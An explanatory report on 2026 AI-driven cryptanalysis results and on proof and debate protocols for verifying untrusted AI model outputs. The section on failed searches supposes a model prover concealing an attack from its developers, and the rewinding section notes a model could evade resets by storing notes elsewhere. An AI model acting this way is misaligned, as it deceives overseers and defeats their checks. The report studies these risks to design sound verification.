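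Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a faster attack on HAWK-256, a small version of a digital signature scheme. Cryptographers had estimated that recovering a secret key would take about 2^64 steps. The new attack takes 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer. If computing power grew fourfold a year, an attacker using the old method would need 13 years of growth to match that speedup.

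The precautions in the previous section don't protect against such a discovery. A fresh hash key makes a stored collision useless, but a better method of finding collisions works for every key. A one-minute deadline limits how long a model can run an attack, but the model may have discovered the attack months earlier and kept it in its weights or notes.

### How the model found its attacks

HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signature schemes that can withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, the problem of finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, which earlier research had not shown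 to be possible.

Anthropic describes the result as halving the effective key size, so HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security. The table adds estimates from The Hacker News (2026) for the two sizes that HAWK's designers proposed for real use, unlike HAWK-256, which is only a practice target for attackers.

| Version | Work before | Work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
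| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack still takes exponential time, and the two larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. But doubling the key size would have made HAWK much less appealing. According to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), the design team withdrew the scheme from the competition in July 2026.

One Anthropic researcher, a theoretical computer scientist with no special expertise in lattices, supervised the search. The researcher mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. The search cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

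A second search, at a similar cost, concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. The best attacks of this type on seven rounds build a huge table of intermediate results and look up values in it. In one stage, the attacker had to try 256 values. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after further improvements the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

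Nobody can carry out this attack, because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 inputs chosen by the attacker. At 16 bytes each, the inputs would total about 6·10^32 bytes.

At first the model refused to look for an attack on AES because it considered an improvement impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems without trying, and the model then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. Once the target was seven rounds, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, all telling it to stick with the target or aim higher. The key idea came three days after the last message. Developing the attack took a billion output tokens.

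The model worked on the AES attack for a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it runs from start to finish on a real key. An attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, also runs from start to finish on a real key. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of inputs and 2^86 steps. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

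These are Anthropic's strongest results as of July, and the company is reporting on its own model. Still, a working key recovery is hard to dispute. Anthropic notes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

### Hash functions

Neither of the two main attacks applies to the arguments described so far. Anthropic states that the HAWK attack does not affect other lattice schemes. The AES attack requires someone to encrypt inputs under a secret key, and a hash tree has no secret key. Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that the two results concern very different areas and differ greatly in quality, which is another reason not to treat them as a general break of cryptography.

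Hash functions matter most here, because Kilian's protocol and Solberg's Sable make no cryptographic assumption except that a hash function is secure. Anthropic reports speed-ups of less than tenfold for existing attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon. Cryptographers had already abandoned SHA-1 because of known collisions. Poseidon is more relevant, because its designers built it from simple arithmetic in a finite field so that a prover can prove statements about hashes with little computation. A tenfold speed-up of a collision search would remove 3.3 bits of security, which seven extra bits of output would restore. Anthropic lists no attacks on SHA-256 or BLAKE3.

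A more general discovery applies, in theory, to every hash function. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that any algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula has a solution needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The time needed by the model's algorithm grows more slowly. The algorithm applies to hash functions because a formula can state, for example, that two different inputs have the same SHA-256 hash.

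However, the algorithm gives no advantage against real hash functions. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm stops trying every possible solution. For the version with the best bound, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The formula for a SHA-256 collision has fewer than 2^30 variables, so the algorithm would try every possible solution, which is much slower than an ordinary collision search.

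### Lattices with and without structure

Learning with errors, the lattice problem behind the single-message proofs for polynomial-time computations, has several versions. The unstructured version describes a lattice with a large table of independent random numbers. The structured versions generate most of the table from a few numbers. In an n × n block with n = 4, for example, the first row (a, b, c, d) determines the second, (−d, a, b, c), and the third, (−c, −d, a, b). With n = 256, a prover has to store 256 numbers per block instead of 65,536. Ring-LWE uses one such block, and Module-LWE arranges several in a grid. The rank, k, is the number of blocks along one side of the grid.

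On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, gives its running time as

n^(poly(k)·log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank, and factors polynomial in the input length are left out. For a fixed rank this is *quasi-polynomial*, which means slightly more than polynomial and far less than exponential.

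The formula is a poor guide to how many steps the attack takes at the sizes in use. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the attack would take 2^64 steps at n = 256. But CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's standards for key exchange and signatures. Older attacks on these standards need far fewer operations, but these attacks are also infeasible. The new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, while both standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security.

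Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that, in its paper, Anthropic calls the attack impractical for the parameters of both standards. According to CIRG, Anthropic also said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. A model prover without a large quantum computer therefore gains nothing from the algorithm.

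Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, had ChatGPT derive an attack on structured LWE from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The attack needs no quantum computer, but it carries over the refutation's enormous thresholds, and the document explicitly does not claim that it is practical.

Cryptographers disagree somewhat about how worrying this is. Ryan advises users of the standards to do nothing for now. Shortly before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that large constants in a running time are very often improved. CIRG also expects improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

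Some arguments, including one in the next section, use a related problem called Module-SIS. The task is to find a combination of given structured vectors that has small coefficients and adds up to zero. CIRG lists versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE among the problems that the quantum algorithm attacks, but not Module-SIS. All of these problems involve short vectors in structured lattices, so the same approach might extend to Module-SIS, depending on the rank and on how small the coefficients have to be. This evidence doesn't show that Module-SIS is broken, but a cautious designer should consider it more exposed than it was in October.

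Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on the mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind these systems. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security.

### Factoring and discrete logarithms

A large quantum computer could break arguments that rely on factoring, such as the 1988 protocol of Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, or on discrete logarithms, such as the commitments in zkLLMPoT. It would need far less computation than the new lattice attack does.

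Elliptic curves, the groups in which most systems now use discrete logarithms, may have become weaker against ordinary computers too. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that in late October, Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum published an algorithm that finds these logarithms in less than exponential time. The algorithm followed from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it is only of theoretical interest unless someone greatly reduces the thresholds.

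The more serious concern is an unpublished attack. In early December the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". British officials confirmed a discovery that had not been made public and said it posed no immediate threat.

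Outsiders have to guess what the discovery is. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the recommended algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured the same larger curve and RSA keys, so the recommendations might look the same without a new attack.

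*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports a rumour that an N-bit elliptic curve now provides N/3 bits of security instead of N/2, and that RSA is unaffected. This would reduce the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to 85. Cook estimates that an attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. By the rough count in the previous section, 2^85 steps is slightly less than a training run of 10^26 operations, although each step of a real attack takes many operations. If the rumour is true, a developer that can afford to train a frontier model might also be able to afford to forge a commitment. A 384-bit curve would restore 128 bits of security.

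The table ranks the assumptions from least to most exposed. The order of the last three is a judgement and could change when the undisclosed discovery becomes public.

| Assumption | Example of use | Known effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hash functions | Kilian's protocol, Sable | No useful new attack |
| Unstructured lattices | Single-message proofs for polynomial-time computations | No better attack, some supporting theory |
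| Structured lattices, including Module-SIS | Commitments in some newer arguments | Quantum attack on related problems, no use at standard sizes |
| Factoring | The 1988 protocol | No new attack published, but a large quantum computer would break it |
| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Commitments in many short proofs | Same quantum weakness, and possibly an undisclosed attack for ordinary computers |

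The assumptions with the most mathematical structure are also the most exposed. Structure makes schemes efficient by allowing shorter keys and letting a prover do arithmetic directly on committed data, but it also gives an attacker more to exploit, such as the symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Aaronson recalls that when NIST chose its structured standards, he asked why people didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to have a clever solution. He says he never got a fully convincing answer.

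### How much does a failed search prove?

The evidence so far arguably does not justify alarm. The practical breaks in July affected only weakened ciphers and a practice version of a scheme that nobody had deployed. Standard hash functions have survived decades of attempts by people and, more recently, by models. NIST's competitions exist to find flaws before anyone depends on a scheme, and people found serious ones without AI. For example, an attack that took an hour on a laptop completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate.

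Many discoveries also leave room for larger parameters. How much larger they must be depends on the kind of discovery. Suppose a designer wants an attack to take 2^128 steps, and ignore constant factors:

- If the attack takes 2^(N/3) steps instead of 2^(N/2), N has to grow from 256 to 384.
- If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, n has to be about 2,550.
- If it takes n³ steps, n has to be about seven trillion.

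The honest prover can easily manage the first of these, and probably the second. The third would make a scheme unusable, so larger parameters don't protect against a fast polynomial-time attack. Larger parameters must also be adopted before a cheating prover uses its discovery.

No one has proved that SHA-256 is collision-resistant. Confidence in a hash function rests largely on people's failure to break it, which depends on their ability as well as the function's strength. A model took 60 hours to find a symmetry in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed, so a similar record for another scheme is now weaker evidence of its security.

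Failed searches by models are hard to interpret too. In the first AES runs, Claude reported that there was "nothing easy to find", but it found a better attack after a few encouraging messages. Stopping at the first report would have made the cipher look stronger than it was. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, which would make failed searches more informative.

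The problem is worse when the searcher is also the prover. Human cryptographers usually publish their attacks because that earns them credit, and users can then switch to something else. A model that tries to pass off false answers has a reason to keep its attack secret. If its developers ask it to test the hash function that their verifier uses and it reports no attack, they can't tell whether it failed to find one or is hiding one. They could ask a different model, but the strongest model is the most likely to find an attack, and it may also be the one whose answers they need to check.

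Users outside the company are in an even weaker position. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased models for its lattice results and that outside cryptographers received the findings two weeks before the public did. For at least that long, a verifier built on published research can rely on an assumption that someone already knows is weaker than the published research suggests.

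For standard hash functions, the calmer view fits the evidence better at present. Models have searched for attacks on several kinds of cryptography, and hash functions have been among the least affected. But this is a judgement about research. We can calculate the chance that a blind search succeeds, such as the 2^−84 in the previous section, but not the chance that a model discovers a better method, and any reasonable estimate of that chance would be far larger. The total error of an argument is at least as uncertain as this chance, however small the other terms are.

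### Relying on fewer assumptions

A designer can remove the more exposed assumptions from a protocol. Sable already does this by using hash trees where zkLLMPoT uses discrete logarithms, but its proofs are large. Compressing them would take less computation if Sable replaced BLAKE3 with an algebraic function such as Poseidon, but the protocol would then depend on a newer and more structured hash function.

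The verifier can also hash everything with two unrelated functions and keep both outputs. A collision in the combined function is a collision in both, so the commitment remains secure if either function does. In the earlier example of Kilian's protocol, each hash would grow from 32 to 64 bytes, and the openings from about 403,000 to 806,000 bytes in total. This protects against an attack on one function, which a longer output from the same function might not do, but it doesn't help if a single new technique breaks both.

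CIRG similarly recommends that cryptographic systems in general combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, use the highest security level the application can support, and let users quickly replace one scheme with another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability to replace schemes, rather than faith in any one algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. A verifier can protect future runs by replacing a weak hash function, but only once someone other than the prover knows it is weak.

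Interactive proofs avoid this problem where they exist, because the soundness of sum-check depends on facts about polynomials that no discovery can change. A user can therefore check the result of a shallow, regular circuit with GKR and a live source of random numbers, without estimating how good the model is at cryptanalysis.

Either kind of protocol can also fail because of a programming error. Before it found mathematical weaknesses, Mythos Preview had found errors in how several major cryptographic libraries implemented sound algorithms. A theorem about sum-check does not protect a user whose verifier fails to check the degree of a polynomial. In the example with the false sum of 4, such a verifier would accept a quadratic that has the required values at 0 and 1 and also meets the true line at a second point. This doubles the prover's chance of escaping detection in that round. The chance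 keeps growing at higher degrees, and a polynomial of degree 100 can agree with the true line at 99 or more of the 101 points.

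## Which kind of soundness is available when the task depends on human judgement?

The protocols described so far need a complete mathematical description of the computation. Many tasks people want to give to AI models have no such description. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a long legal contract. Whether a clause is acceptable depends on a lawyer's judgement, which nobody can write down as a circuit, but the verifier can ask a lawyer.

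Theorists model such a source of answers as an *oracle*. Anyone can send it a query and get an answer in one step, but nobody can see how it reaches that answer. An oracle can also stand for the web, a database or a laboratory test. The computation is an ordinary procedure that consults the oracle at certain steps, such as "ask the lawyer about each clause, and approve the contract if every answer is yes". According to Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a verifier needs help with such a procedure when running it in full would give a safe answer but take too many resources.

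### Why sum-check fails with an oracle

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. Suppose that a contract can include either of two optional clauses, and the lawyer approves it if it includes exactly one of them. With x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 for a clause that is present and 0 for one that is absent, this polynomial gives the lawyer's four answers:

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

At the random point (5, 7), the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 12 − 70, which is 43 modulo 101. The lawyer can't supply this number, because no contract corresponds to x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 7. The verifier could calculate it from the lawyer's answers about real contracts, but would need all four. For example, if the lawyer also approved the contract with both clauses, the polynomial would be x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and its value at the same point would be 78. With 30 optional clauses, the verifier would need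 more than a billion answers.

Kilian's protocol has a similar problem. The prover can write down a list of answers and prove that the procedure approves the contract if the lawyer gives those answers, but this does not show that the lawyer would give them.

A protocol *relativises* if it still works when all parties and the computation can query an arbitrary oracle. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has a rule of thumb, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The institute intends the rule for cases where the verifier relies on something like human judgement. Other techniques can work with a stronger verifier, such as the programs that Amit and colleagues use. Relativising is also only a minimum requirement, because an oracle represents the limits of human insight but not those of the model.

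### An obstacle that limiting the prover does not remove

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proved that no protocol can meet this requirement for every computation and still let the verifier skip most of the queries. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are random but fixed. The proof builds on similar earlier results, including a 1994 result that IP = PSPACE fails when everyone can query a random oracle.

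A simplified version of the argument uses a procedure that makes a million yes-or-no queries to the oracle and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Suppose the number is odd, and a cheating prover claims that it is even. The prover picks one query at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves like an honest prover. The pretended answer makes the number even, so the prover sends the messages that would convince the verifier if the claim were true.

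The verifier can detect the change only by asking the oracle that one question. It can't tell from the prover's messages which question that is, because the altered answers look as random as the real ones. If the verifier asks 1,000 questions, it has at most a 0.1% chance of finding the changed answer, and otherwise it accepts. To reduce the soundness error to 1/2, it would have to ask half a million questions.

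This way of cheating takes hardly any more computation than being honest, so a limit on computing power that excluded the cheating prover would exclude the honest one too. Barbara and colleagues prove their result for computational soundness as well, and for protocols with any amount of interaction. A hash tree would not help here, because it only prevents the prover from changing its data after committing, and these data are wrong from the start.

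For search problems, the result also removes the main advantage of Kilian's protocol, its short communication. If checking a solution requires oracle queries, the prover may have to send roughly as many bits as the solution contains, even if the verifier can make any polynomial number of queries.

The theorem rules out protocols that work with a random oracle, but a lawyer's answers are not random. It does not rule out protocols that rely on a known property of the oracle or of the computation.

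### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues published protocols for computations whose result doesn't depend on any small set of answers. A computation that makes ℓ oracle queries is *ε-robust* if changing at most εℓ of the answers never changes its output. Suppose 650 of 1,000 reviewers prefer the first of two drafts. The first draft would still have a majority if up to 149 of them (14.9%) changed their answers. But if the computation checked whether the number of reviewers who prefer the first draft is even, changing a single answer would change the result.

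When a computation chooses later questions based on earlier answers, one changed answer can change many later questions. In that case, the definition counts only answers that are wrong for the question actually asked.

Chen and colleagues require robustness on every possible input. Even a majority vote fails this strict condition, because some votes are close. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026), requires robustness only on the input that the prover makes a claim about.

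Robustness makes spot checks useful because any list of answers that supports a false claim must contain more than εℓ wrong ones. With ε = 0.01, at least one answer in a hundred is wrong, and 200 random checks have only about a 13% chance of missing all the wrong ones. But the verifier does not have the list, and a prover that learns the positions first could give correct answers there and wrong ones elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prevent this in two ways, one for each kind of soundness.

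### The interactive proof

The simpler version covers computations that fix all their questions in advance, such as one that asks about each clause of a contract. It has four steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and writes down every question with the oracle's answer.
2. The two parties run an *interactive proof of proximity*. In such a protocol, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects, with high probability, if the list is far from every list that would make the claim true. For a soundness error of 2^−σ, it needs to read on the order of σ/ε entries.
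3. The prover sends these entries. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.
4. The prover uses GKR to show that the computation really asks these questions at these positions.

Steps 3 and 4 force the prover to send the right questions with the right answers, so its entries must match the true list, which depends only on the input and the oracle. If the claim is false, robustness guarantees that the true list is far from every list that would support it, so the proof of proximity fails however much computing power the prover has.

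Step 4 doesn't work if the questions depend on earlier answers, because GKR can't handle a computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the questions into d levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. The parties run one proof of proximity per level, from the last to the first, and use GKR only for the first-level questions.

A proof of proximity shows only that *some* list close to the true one leads to the questions the prover sent. The prover could otherwise rely on different such lists in different proofs, so it first sends a checksum of each level's list.

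Take the list 7, 2, 4, 9 and use two numbers as its checksum, the sum and a weighted sum, both modulo 101:

- 7 + 2 + 4 + 9 = 22
- 1·7 + 2·2 + 3·4 + 4·9 = 59

The checksum becomes 23 and 62 if the prover changes the third number to 5, or 23 and 61 if it changes the second number to 3. Lists that differ from the true one in at most one place all have different checksums, so the checksum determines which of them the prover is using.

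Lists that differ in more places can share a checksum. The list 8, 0, 5, 9 also gives 22 and 59, but it differs from the true list in three places, and the proof of proximity already rules out lists that far away. Together, the checksum and the proof fix the list even for a prover with unlimited computing power, which a hash tree does not. The drawback is that allowing for r wrong entries takes a checksum of about 2r numbers, and here r is εℓ.

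### The argument

The argument uses a hash tree to fix the list:

1. The verifier sends a key for the hash function.
2. The prover runs the computation, puts all ℓ questions and answers into a hash tree, and sends the root.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this root for which the computation asks exactly these questions and, given these answers, produces the claimed output.
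4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle.

The root fixes the list before the verifier picks the positions, so the argument needs no separate levels when questions depend on earlier answers. If the claim is false, the chance that every check passes is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e^−2, or about 0.14. The prover can do better only by finding a hash collision or breaking Kilian's protocol. Chen and colleagues round the total up to a soundness error of 1/2.

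### What each guarantee costs

The table lists the four protocols of Chen and colleagues. The input has n bits and the circuit has depth D. The bounds omit logarithmic factors and, for the arguments, factors that depend on the security parameter. The last protocol requires the oracle itself to be a low-degree polynomial.

| Protocol | Soundness | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
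| Proof, questions fixed in advance | Information-theoretic | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Proof, questions depend on answers | Information-theoretic | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Argument for robust computations | Computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Argument for low-degree oracles | Computational | n | 1 | log n |

Consider a computation with a million oracle queries and ε = 0.01. One run of the argument for robust computations takes 200 queries and has a soundness error of at most 1/2. Twenty runs take 4,000 queries and, if the errors multiply, reduce the error to 2^−20, about one in a million. A single run with 1,380 queries gives the same protection, since 0.99^1380 is just below 2^−20. This figure leaves out the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography.

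If a lawyer needs five minutes per question, answering all one million would take about 83,000 hours, or 40 working years. Answering 4,000 would take 333 hours, and answering 1,380 would take 115 hours.

With fixed questions, the interactive proof needs a similar number of answers. For an error of 2^−20, σ/ε is 2,000, before constant and logarithmic factors. Communication differs much more because, like the verifier's time, it has a term that grows with εℓD. At depth 20, εℓD is 200,000 and 1/ε is 100. Communication includes both, each multiplied by σ and by the length of a question.

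The verifier can reduce the larger term, εℓD, by running the protocol with any smaller ε, because a computation that tolerates 1% of wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%. This increases the other term, 1/ε. The two terms are equal when ε = 1/√(ℓD), which is about 0.00022 here. Each is then about 4,500, so their sum falls from about 200,000 to about 9,000.

But the number of oracle queries grows with 1/ε, so it rises by a factor of 45. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a query is a database lookup, but not if it takes five minutes of a lawyer's time. With a human judge, the verifier should keep ε as large as robustness allows and accept the extra communication.

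When the questions are fixed, assuming a limit on the prover's computing power mainly saves work for computers. It saves human judgement only when questions depend on earlier answers, because the interactive proof then needs about d times as many queries. For a procedure with 100 levels, the lawyer would have to answer about 100 times as many questions.

### Resetting the model instead of hashing its answers

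The protocol of Guan and colleagues makes few queries and is also sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It uses rewinding, which in Kilian's protocol is only a step in the security proof. If the prover is a model on a machine the verifier controls, the verifier can rewind it by saving and restoring the model's state.

The model computes its long list but does not send it, and the verifier saves the model's state at that moment. To read an entry, the verifier restores this state and asks for that entry alone. The model can't adapt its answer to the other questions, because it has not received them in the restored state. All its answers therefore come from one fixed list, and no hash function is needed.

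For robust computations, this gives a soundness error of at most 1/3, even if questions depend on earlier answers, and the number of oracle queries is proportional to 1/ε. After reading the circuit once, the verifier takes about n + 1/ε time per claim, ignoring logarithmic factors. Guan and colleagues also converted an existing hash-based proof system to this method, and its prover ran about twice as fast.

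The verifier has to make sure the model keeps no memory across resets, rather than limit the model's computing power. Soundness fails if the model can store a note somewhere the verifier does not reset, such as a file on another machine.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a small classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation queried it on as many as 67 million random six-pixel views of the same image and took a majority vote. For a soundness error of 2^−40, the verifier needed about 76 queries, regardless of the number of views. For the largest computations, the honest prover took about 60 times as long as running them directly.

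The number of queries was low because these computations were robust, with a median ε of 0.30 to 0.32. Guan and colleagues had selected images where the vote was not close, and they could calculate ε because they had all the answers. A verifier that can't get all the answers has to assume a value for ε. If that value is too high, a false claim may rest on too few wrong answers for the spot checks to catch reliably.

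### Is a contract robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a handful of answers is not very meaningful. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by adding redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The paper's own contract example shows how demanding the robustness assumption is. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, one of which would bankrupt the client. If the procedure approves a contract only when every clause is acceptable, a single answer can decide the result, so the procedure is not 0.01-robust. Checking 200 clauses at random finds the bad one with a probability of at most 20%.

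Asking several lawyers about each clause protects against one careless lawyer, but it doesn't let the verifier skip clauses. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses and the majority decides, for a total of 101,000 answers. Even if the lawyers are unanimous, changing 51 answers about one clause changes the result. The procedure therefore tolerates only 50 wrong answers, so ε is about 0.0005. At 2/ε queries per run, the argument would need about 4,000 queries, four times the number of clauses. Hiring more lawyers doesn't help, because the number of tolerated errors grows only in proportion to the total number of answers.

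Robustness suits questions about averages and majorities, such as whether most readers would find a summary accurate, but not tasks where one hidden flaw matters. Those include many of the tasks for which people would most want a proof. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how to turn the idea of redundancy into a theory.

Even a robust procedure can fail if people make the same mistake repeatedly. Irving identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and the same is true here. Suppose lawyers consistently misjudge one type of clause, and 3% of the questions are about that type. A procedure with ε = 0.01 can then give the wrong result. The verifier consults the same lawyers, so its checks would not reveal the error. Soundness guarantees only that the output is what the procedure would produce from these lawyers' answers.

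### Oracles with more structure

Other protocols do not require robustness and rely instead on a property of the oracle. The last protocol in the table uses an oracle O that is a low-degree polynomial over a large field, so, as in GKR, changing a single answer changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question to the oracle O and F(i) is its answer. The prover then uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation produces the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u, the prover opens G(u) and F(u), and the verifier queries O once to check that F(u) = O(G(u)). For a circuit with S gates and an oracle of degree k, a false F passes this check at no more than S·k points. With a million gates, degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 elements, the chance that a false F passes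 is at most about 2^−98.

The commitments also rely on the hardness of SIS, the problem of finding short vectors in certain lattices. Its structured version, Module-SIS, has looked less secure since the lattice results of 2026.

A human judge can't serve as this oracle, because the random point almost never corresponds to a meaningful question, just as (5, 7) did not correspond to a contract. A database can serve as one, because any table of answers extends to a polynomial, but somebody trustworthy has to evaluate that polynomial. Its value at a random point depends on every entry in the table, as the example with two clauses showed, so a single query to a database the size of the web could take an enormous amount of work.

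In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) suppose instead that the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with a public key. If a physician signs every answer together with the question, the verifier never has to consult the physician. The prover can use an argument such as Kilian's to show that it has a complete record of the computation in which every answer has a valid signature.

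This protocol works for every computation, including those that aren't robust, such as checking a contract that may have one fatal clause. To misreport an answer, a prover would have to forge a signature. The protocol needs only collision-resistant hash functions, but its soundness is computational, since a prover with unlimited computing power could forge signatures. The verifier also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret.

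### Where does the honest prover get its answers?

In all these protocols, the honest prover needs the oracle's answer to every question. The theory sets no limit on how often it can query the oracle. But if the oracle is a lawyer, answering a million questions would take the 40 years of work that the protocol was meant to save.

Signatures still require human effort, because a person has to sign every answer. They are most useful when the answers already exist or are needed anyway, as with the results of medical examinations or laboratory tests.

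Without signatures, a model could predict the lawyer's answers, but the protocols for robust computations reject after a single mismatch. If the model predicts each answer with 99.9% accuracy, it has about an 82% chance of passing 200 checks and about a 2% chance of passing 4,000. With 4,000 checks, the verifier would usually reject a correct result, even though a 0.1% error rate cannot change the output of a 0.01-robust computation. A correct prediction can also fail a check if the lawyer gives a different answer on another day, since the definitions treat an oracle as a fixed function.

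A more tolerant verifier could reject only if, say, more than 0.5% of the sampled answers differ. With enough samples, this would distinguish a list with 0.1% wrong answers from one with more than 1%. The published soundness theorems cover only the strict test, so the tolerant version would need its own proof.

### Tasks that nobody can describe

All these protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, even though it lacks the means to carry it out. For the contract, somebody must have written down which questions to ask the lawyer and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open what a verifier can do without such a description, as when people train a model on a task they don't know how to do themselves. If a model proposes a strategy for an unprecedented lawsuit, for example, there may be no known list of questions that would determine whether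 the strategy is good. The verifier then has no circuit for GKR or Kilian's protocol and cannot define robustness.

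## What does debate assume about the computing power of each side?

A contract with one fatal clause is hard to check with the single-prover protocols in the previous section because the verifier doesn't know where to look. A second prover could point to the clause. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a protocol of this kind, called *debate*, as a way to train AI models. Two models take turns making short statements, a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each model for winning.

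The defender is the model that supports a claim, and the challenger is the model that disputes it. The honest side is whichever model is right. The verifier is a person or a procedure that consults one.

### A game that works with any oracle

The earlier contract has two optional clauses, and the lawyer approves it if it includes exactly one of them. The defender claims that, whether or not the first clause is included, some decision about the second will make the contract acceptable. To test this, the challenger decides on the first clause, the defender decides on the second, and the verifier asks the lawyer about the result. The defender can always win by including the second clause if the challenger leaves out the first and leaving it out otherwise, so the claim is true.

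Reversing the order gives a false claim, that some choice for the first clause makes the contract acceptable whatever is chosen for the second. The defender now moves first and the challenger copies the defender's choice, so the contract has both clauses or neither, and the lawyer rejects it.

Even with 30 optional clauses, the verifier asks about only one contract. It is a real contract, unlike the point (5, 7) in sum-check, so the game works with any oracle.

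Logicians call such a claim a quantified formula, because it alternates between "for every" and "there is". Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, so a polynomial-time verifier can settle any of them if both debaters play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verifier can decide any function computed by a circuit with s gates by reading only log s + 3 bits of the debate, which is 23 bits for a circuit with 2^20 gates.

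### The honest side has to find the lie

Perfect play can take an enormous amount of computation. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are six primes up to 16. Suppose the defender claims that there are seven:

1. The defender has to split the total between the two halves of the range. It says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
2. The challenger knows that the second half contains only 11 and 13, so it disputes that half.
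3. The defender splits the three primes again, with one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The challenger disputes the second group.
4. After two more splits, the defender has to claim that 15 is prime, and the verifier checks this one number.

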